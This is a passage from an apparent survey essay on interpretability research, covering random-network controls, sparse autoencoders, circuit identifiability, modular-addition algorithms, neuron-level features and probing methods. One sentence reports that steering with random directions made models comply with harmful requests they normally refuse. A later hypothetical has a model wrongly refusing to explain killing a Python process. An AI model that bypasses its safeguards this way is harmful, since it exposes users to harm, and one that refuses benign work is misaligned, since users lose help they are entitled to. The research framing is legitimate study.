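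A comparison with a randomised network can show different things depending on which parts are randomised. One test on Pythia-160m kept the trained vectors for each token and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of places. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore seem to improve the model's information about geography, but much of that information was already in the token vectors.

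### Sparse autoencoders that ought to fail

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how easy their dictionary entries are to interpret. A language model describes an entry from texts on which it is active, and then a language model uses the description to predict where the entry is active in other texts. The entry's score measures how accurate these predictions are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In many cases, the scores for the trained and randomised models were similar. When they fed a trained model random noise, so that no word had a consistent vector, the scores fell close to chance.

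In the random models, entries tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, however deep the layer. In the trained models, entries in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties. An entry that is active only on the word "copper" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score, but the network needn't have learned anything about copper. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoders may describe a random network correctly, because such a network may preserve the structure of its input.

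Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Some of their autoencoders kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values, and others could move each direction only a limited distance from its random start. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, restricted autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.73 for editing facts without disturbing others, compared with 0.72.

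The closest matches mostly came from the autoencoders whose directions could move, and these were only partly random. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these autoencoders could still learn a lot. Autoencoders with completely fixed directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%, and scoring about 0.6 for editing. But their best single entry for a concept identified it as accurately as in an ordinary autoencoder, probably because a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some good matches by chance. The experiment is better evidence against the scores than against the autoencoders, and Korznikov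 and colleagues present it that way.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example, making some features much more common than others. Four designs of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, so they could not be ranked by reconstruction error. But one of them, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active entries per example, found 43% of the true features, while the others found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

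### Counting the explanations of a small network

A method can also fail by finding too many explanations for a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

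Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers with three neurons each. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "x1 or x2, but not both" and "x1 without x2, or x2 without x1". Méloux and colleagues counted everything that passed each test perfectly:

| Candidate | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | gives the right answers when everything else is deleted | 85 |
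| Interpretations of those circuits | assigns each neuron a logic gate that fits its activations | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Places where the network might run either of two algorithms | 100% interchange intervention accuracy | 159, including some for each algorithm |

A circuit can have so many interpretations because a neuron's activations don't specify which values mean "true" and which mean "false". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if we count any positive value as "true", but "and" if we count only 2 as "true". An interpretation also has to fit the later neurons, but many combinations do.

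Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm could be located rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

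### Does it matter if many explanations pass?

Some of these explanations are compatible. Suppose neurons A and B each copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". Either neuron alone is enough to produce every answer, so both {A} and {B} pass as circuits. We can't choose between them by simplicity, because the two neurons play the same role. "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true, and we go wrong only if we call one circuit the whole mechanism.

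*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which uses this example, also shows that more interventions can identify the better answer. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but someone who thinks only B matters would predict 0. Only the circuit with both neurons passes a test that includes interventions like this. The 85 XOR circuits passed a test that only involved deleting parts, so a wider range of interventions might eliminate many of them.

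The 159 results are harder to dismiss, because interchange interventions are a more demanding test. Some of the results may only locate the same value at different points in the network. But the two algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they are conflicting descriptions of what the network computes between input and output.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network. They point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. The comparison holds only if the explanations agree about every experiment, including those nobody has done. XOR has four basic inputs, and two explanations that agree on all four could still disagree about what further training would do. In that case, the evidence is incomplete.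 Until someone collects more, researchers should report that several explanations fit, instead of picking the one their software happened to return.

### Networks built from programs

To check whether a method finds the right circuit, researchers need a network whose circuit they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents one way to make such networks, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its programs calculates the share of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head averages the marks. For the text "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the output at the last token is one half.

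Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and a separate perpendicular direction for every variable, so nothing is in superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to carry out the same internal steps as the compiled ones. They decided in advance which heads and MLP layers should do each step of the program. During training, they patched these parts and adjusted the weights until the network's answers changed as the program's would. They also patched the remaining parts and penalised any effect on the answer, because otherwise those parts contributed to the computation. The 86 small networks in the collection have weights that look much more like those of ordinary networks.

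They then used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits, scoring each method by how well it ranked connections in the true circuit above the rest. ACDC, which prunes connections, did well and beat node-level subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison on circuits people had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two methods. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of measuring it, did poorly, but a refined version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

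These rankings may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until every patch gave the intended result, and small gradients would put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The known circuits can also be questioned, because replacing the activations of parts outside them with averages had no effect, but setting those activations to zero did.

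### Clocks and pizzas

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers didn't know in advance how a network would do this, but the task is simple enough for them to work it out in detail. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113. To add a and b, it takes these steps:

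1. Place each number on a circle by storing the cosine and sine of its angle, wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are.
2. Multiply and combine these values to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its equivalent for sines.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
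4. Add up the scores from five circles with different values of k, so that the right answer stands out from its rivals.

Nanda and colleagues found these cosines and sines in the weights and activations. A formula using only the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's output reduced the network's already tiny error on unseen sums. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

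Not all networks do modular addition this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a similar transformer, whose attention was fixed so that it couldn't depend on the input, used another method. They call the original method the clock and the new one the pizza.

A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The point halfway between them lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. With a single circle, this method can't distinguish the sums of numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

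For a single circle, the two methods give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza's scores shrink as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle. The clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed like decent evidence for the clock if no one had known about the pizza. A comparison with random networks wouldn't have exposed that mistake, because a wrong algorithm can still fit a trained network much better than a random one.

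Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step by running every input through the MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this confirms what the MLP does but not how, so their account of that step was still a mechanism sketch.

It's also debatable whether the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons raises the scores of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups together pick out one. The networks are alike at that level of description, but predicting which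 sums a network will do worse on still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

### From small networks to large ones

Results from small networks only sometimes hold in larger ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports finding the trigonometry of modular addition in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model that adds numbers shown as images. But Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, rather than on the twelve-position clock that results from small networks might suggest.

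An earlier study had found that interpretability scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues found that the scores also separated trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia model fairly well, but that the gap narrowed as model size increased.

It is hard to predict whether large models will have more competing explanations than small ones. In the logic networks, adding neurons increased the number of explanations but adding tasks reduced it, and a large language model has far more neurons and tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues did find that different circuits can do the same job in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

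Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with one task won't succeed in a large model. This reasoning is plausible for most failures, but less so for a failure caused by the benchmark's unusually small gradients. Success on the benchmark is even weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a language model, because a language model's components are shared with other tasks and each benchmark network has only one.

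Random controls don't require the same extrapolation, because researchers can run them on the large model itself. Some take little compute because they don't require retraining the model, such as randomising a single block of layers or shuffling the labels that a probe has to predict.

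## Whether features are real parts of a network

Korznikov and colleagues could count the true features that an autoencoder found because they had made the data themselves. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. If a sparse autoencoder produces an entry that is active on mentions of Paris, this leaves open whether the model had a Paris feature before anyone trained the autoencoder.

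Realists think features exist regardless of the method used to find them, so a dictionary can represent them incorrectly or leave some out. Instrumentalists treat a dictionary's entries as useful summaries of the activations. They accept that one dictionary can be more convenient than another, but see no further question about which is correct.

Daniel Dennett defended a position between these in "Real Patterns" (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item, even if nobody has noticed it. Suppose a row of 1,000 dots alternates between runs of ten black and ten white, except that ten dots are the wrong colour. Listing the dots takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule takes perhaps 30 bits, and locating each of the ten exceptions takes about 10, for a total of about 130. He also tied patterns to prediction, since someone who knows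 the rule can bet on the next dot. He accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, tolerate different amounts of error, and both be right.

We can do a similar count of bits for a dictionary. Suppose an activation vector has 2,304 numbers, and an autoencoder rebuilds it from 50 of its 65,536 entries. Naming an entry takes 16 bits and recording its coefficient perhaps 8, so the 50 entries take 1,200 bits. We then need to record only the reconstruction error, not the full vector. If the error has a fraction r of the original variance, each number takes roughly ½ log₂(1/r) fewer bits at the same precision. The values of r below are those of Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary and fixed random dictionaries.

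| Dictionary | r | Bits saved on the error | Saved after paying for the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 3,150 | 1,950 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.42 | 1,440 | 240 |

The calculation is crude and ignores the size of the dictionary itself, which we could spread over billions of tokens. Still, it shows how a trained dictionary could capture a pattern that a random one mostly misses, though other dictionaries might capture it too.

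### Steering and Hacking's electrons

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking described physicists who changed the charge on a ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons. He concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". Researchers do something similar when they steer a model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction w to its activations h:

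h′ = h + αw

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

If being able to manipulate a direction were enough to make it a real feature, every direction would be one, because anyone can add any vector to a network's activations. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov and colleagues found that adding even random directions made models comply with some harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.

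Hacking's own argument requires more than this. Physicists know enough about what electrons do to build instruments that use them to study other things. By analogy, a feature should have the particular effect we expect from its label, and we should be able to use it to find out something else. The GPT-4o feature for morally questionable characters meets this standard fairly well, because researchers used it to investigate why narrow training caused broader misbehaviour.

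Dana Arad and colleagues reported in 2025 that dictionary entries that respond to a clear pattern in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. Choosing entries by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful. A label based on the texts that activate an entry may therefore be a poor guide to what the entry does.

Steering also works with other units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as an autoencoder's dictionary entries do, and that changing small sets of neurons can change the model's answers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do. So if dictionary entries are real because they can steer a model,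 neurons are real too. A realist who thinks only one of these is the network's true set of parts needs different evidence.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Agreement between separately trained networks is better evidence that features are real, because neither network's features could have come from the other. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries on two one-layer transformers with different random starting weights. They found many matching entries, including one for Arabic script in each dictionary.

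In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries each had about 131,000 entries for one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared in both. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

A realist can reply that the model has more features than the dictionary has room for, so each run finds a different sample. The 30% of features that the runs share also needs explaining, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost never close. If the realist is right, the number of distinct features should level off as researchers add more runs. If it keeps growing in proportion to the number of runs, the unshared entries are probably products of the training procedure.

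The amount of agreement also depends on the method. Xiangchen Song and colleagues (2025) chose their dictionary design carefully and reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched entries of dictionaries trained separately on language model activations. Thomas Fel and colleagues made dictionaries for vision models more stable by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. But stability alone doesn't make a dictionary correct, since directions chosen at random once and reused in every run would match perfectly.

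Neuroscience has had a similar problem, even without random seeds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups analysed the same brain data to answer the same question and got different results.

Some researchers try to limit false discoveries directly. Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar (2025) used a method called knockoffs to find which of 512 entries from a dictionary for Pythia-70M carry information about whether a text is positive or negative. The method gives each entry an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations with the other entries but no extra information about the label. An entry counts as a discovery only if it is more informative about the label than its counterpart by a large enough margin. With the expected share of false discoveries held to 10%, 129 entries passed. That limit is guaranteed only if the counterparts closely resemble real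 entries, but they were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas real entries are usually zero. The test also shows only that an entry is informative about sentiment, and the model might not use it.

### Splitting, absorption and circles

A larger dictionary adds features that a smaller one lacks, but it may also replace a general entry with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many of them broke down further. An entry for Einstein, for example, divided into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If neither the general entries nor the specific ones are basic, it is hard to say which dictionary lists the model's real features.

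David Chanin and colleagues described a related problem called absorption. They found entries that seemed to mark words beginning with a certain letter but were inactive on some of those words. The sparsity penalty can produce this. Suppose a model marks "starts with S" by a direction p and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length one. Its activation for "short" is then p + c. Two dictionaries can rebuild this exactly:

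| Entries in the dictionary | Coefficients for "short" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | 0 and √2 | about 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary, even though its "starts with S" entry misses "short". Because "short" always starts with S, the entry for "short" can also represent the first letter without causing errors elsewhere. A realist can simply say that the model represents the letter and the dictionary fails to capture this. An instrumentalist has to say that the "starts with S" entry predicts first letters poorly, which is also true and is reason enough to want a better dictionary.

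Other features may not be single directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that some language models place the days of the week around a circle. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate it into parts that are either independent or never present together. A circle meets neither condition. Its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, so knowing one leaves at most two values for the other, and both are non-zero at most points. An autoencoder has to cover the circle with separate directions, and another autoencoder might divide it in different places. This counts against the view that every feature is a direction, but a realist can say that the circle is the feature. Finding a circle doesn't show that the model computes with it, since Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers.

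### Cammarata's case for neurons

All of these problems concern dictionaries, which researchers may never have needed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that a network's natural units are its own neurons. A dictionary belongs to a second model that only approximates the network. Cammarata helped produce the evidence of superposition that led researchers to use dictionaries, and now thinks that he and others misread it.

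One example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in Inception v1 in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it. It was the only such circuit they published. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no second circuit with the right structure.

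Cammarata also retrained Inception v1, the vision network, using design changes like those later researchers had made to help deep layers learn. He kept the size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he found that 99–100% were in the retrained version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network, one neuron might cover cars in general, while a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks store unrelated things together when they run out of neurons, the small ones should have been full of arbitrary mixtures, but they weren't. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't make Inception v1's neurons hard to interpret, although it comes from one family of image networks.

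For language models, Cammarata relies on audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such a model can activate positively or negatively, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

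He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron responds to a widening range of inputs during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then expanded to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. In sets of neurons he examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations weren't arbitrary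 mixtures, but those samples were small. He had removed the overall figure from the essay but restored it because early readers wanted a rough number.

Counting poles also gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two poles with one job each. And with enough ingenuity, people can connect almost any two jobs by a chain of small steps. To test for this, researchers could mix random pairs of jobs from different neurons with the real pairs and see how often a judge who doesn't know which are which calls the random pairs related. Predicting an offshoot before it appears in training would be even more convincing.

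### Tests and replies

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. These are the kinds of predictions Dennett wanted from a pattern. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

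A neuron's effect can also be simpler than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and in one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Both times it adds the token "John". An automated description of when this neuron is active didn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

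*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, questions whether sparse means simple. It allowed a 2.9% rise in loss in each of 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it had to keep rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to follow a large model's reasoning, because they have to read all the neurons that were kept.

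Others doubt how widely the results apply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, praises the Goodfire work but notes that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's behavior well on ordinary text might fail on prompts unlike any the researchers studied. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts, who called Cammarata's argument a hunch, also said it does not make the underlying problems any easier, and that Hilton thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

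Even if a network's neurons showed no superposition, other parts of the network might. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers probably use something like superposition in the residual stream, where many components have to share a limited space, but not in their neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

### Connections that do nothing useful

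Sharing the residual stream causes a problem even for someone who has found the right features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) examines a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. A virtual weight measures how strongly one token promotes another along the direct path. It is the dot product of the vector that the first token writes to the stream and the vector that reads out the second. The path has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, virtual weights, but the vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each weight independently, and some end up large by accident.

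For example, when the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", the last token is "IN" and the next should be "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Olah, Turner and Conerly had studied such weights in artificial examples in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), but this one comes from a trained transformer.

To find others, Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the average loss. Harmful weights therefore have negative helpfulness. A weight's size predicted neither well. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

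Describing a whole one-layer model with dictionary entries in place of its neurons takes about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million original parameters. Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of these virtual weights and raise the loss by only about 0.01. Roughly half of a random sample of the virtual weights had positive helpfulness on average. Even after filtering, tens of millions would remain. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would give a simpler description.

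The "utions" example is hard to attribute to a bad dictionary, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens. It also poses a problem for simple realism. The weight affects the model's calculation, but it counts as interference only because of the text the researchers used to measure its effects.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing features first. Instead of splitting activations into directions, it splits the weights into parts and asks which parts the network needs for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

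W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. The goal is for as few terms as possible to matter for any input, and for the output to stay the same whichever combination of the other terms is removed. Testing combinations matters because two terms might cancel, so that removing both changes nothing even though removing either alone changes the answer. Since nobody can test every combination, the method relies partly on an adversary that searches for the most damaging one.

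They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 terms were in use overall, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Some terms combined weights from several attention heads, which you couldn't see from a list of heads or neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues also report less splitting than with dictionaries trained on activations. Linsefors, who worked on the project, notes that the method found fewer terms in use in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which we might not expect if the neurons were in superposition.

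In some decompositions, a single term also did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether its input was positive or negative. Removing supposedly unimportant terms caused more damage when the adversary had longer to search. After 20 steps, the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, compared with 67.2 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but at 320 steps these terms clearly had a large effect on the predictions.

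Their results also suggest caution about small rises in loss. Using only the terms of the decomposition, with random partial removals, raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, or 4.8%. The original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues call modest could also represent a considerable loss of ability, although it comes from a much larger model, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

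### Findings that could decide between the positions

The best evidence for realism would be methods with different assumptions finding the same units. Researchers could test this on one small model by auditing its neurons, training dictionaries with many seeds, and decomposing its weights. If the results kept matching and new seeds stopped adding new features, it would be hard to dismiss the features as artifacts of the methods. Agreement between networks already makes realism plausible for a few features, such as the one for Arabic script, but there is no comparable evidence for a complete list of features.

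Dennett's view would instead fit best if the methods kept finding different units, and each set compressed the activations and predicted new experiments much better than a random set. That seems roughly true now, since dictionaries and neurons both support useful predictions.

Instrumentalism would look right if labels predicted well only on the kinds of text used to write them, and if carefully matched random units served most purposes as well as learned features. Partly random dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones on several common scores. Researchers could test the labels directly by writing them for neurons and dictionary entries from ordinary text, then checking which ones still predict activations and ablation effects on adversarial prompts.

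## When an internal state represents something

We could know a network's real units without knowing what any of them represents, or whether they represent anything. The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation has to explain how it functions as one. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the round. Saying that the pin represents the pulled trigger would add nothing to this causal explanation. Ramsey thought many supposed representations were like firing pins, because theorists had shown only that they respond reliably to something. He was more sympathetic to states that serve as parts of a map or model, which a system can use in place of the thing it depicts.

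### Three conditions and an experiment for each

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns philosophers' requirements into experiments. Suppose we suspect that some activations h in a language model represent whether a request is harmful. There are three conditions:

- Information: h carries information about whether the request is harmful.
- Use: the model uses this information to do its task.
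- Misrepresentation: h can be wrong, for example by marking a harmless request as harmful.

The last condition separates representing from merely carrying information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of representing the temperature, so only the thermometer can misrepresent it.

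To test for information, we train a probe to predict the property Z from h and check it on new inputs. The probe's average loss gives a lower bound on the information that h carries:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

Here H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we look at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all requests are harmful, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that h carries at least 0.8 bits of information about Z.

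We test whether the model uses the information by removing it from h, leaving the rest of h unchanged, and checking whether the model does worse in the way we expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular and the model now produces each word half the time, it was using that information. If it switches to "was" 99% of the time, we have probably disturbed something else.

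We can test whether an internal state h misrepresents an input by changing h in a case where the model makes a mistake. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. If it refuses because h wrongly represents the request as harmful, then replacing h with the value it takes on a harmless request should make the model answer.

Nobody can run these experiments perfectly, because they require considering every way the model might read the information and holding every other property fixed. Harding treats them as ideals that real experiments approach by training several probes for the property in question and for other properties the intervention might disturb.

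*Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but rejects the misrepresentation condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything on their own. A model could refuse by mistake even when h is accurate, if a later layer misuses h. But if h could never be wrong, it would be hard to say how h differs from the rock.

### When the probe learns the answer

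The inequality above holds however powerful the probe is, so using a strong probe doesn't lead us to overestimate how much information the activations carry, though it can lead us to overestimate what the network has done with that information. For example, activations that preserve every word of a sentence also carry information about its grammar, even if the network has never analysed the grammar.

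Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem using ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then gave each word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags instead. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag.

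| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe does almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on real and random tags was larger on the second. Probes may do better on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

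*Use and usability* (2026) notes that restricting the decoder also gives us a way to define error. If we count only information that a linear decoder can read, the best decoder will make some mistakes, and we might call these misrepresentations. But the information can help explain behaviour only if it also reaches other parts of the system, which no control on a probe can show.

### A network that learned Othello

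Othello is a two-player game played on an 8 × 8 board. A player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, you have to know the current colour of every disc as well as where people have played.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of tile names, such as C5, without the rules or any picture of the board. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

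They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of tiles at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on a network with random weights. If these probes had been computing the board from the moves, their error rate on the random network should have been lower.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output was a board with one tile changed. They had to repeat the edit in the following layers, which otherwise partly restored the original board. If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the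 edit. For boards that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned which moves follow those positions by seeing them in training games, so it seems to apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board its activations describe.

### "Mine" and "yours"

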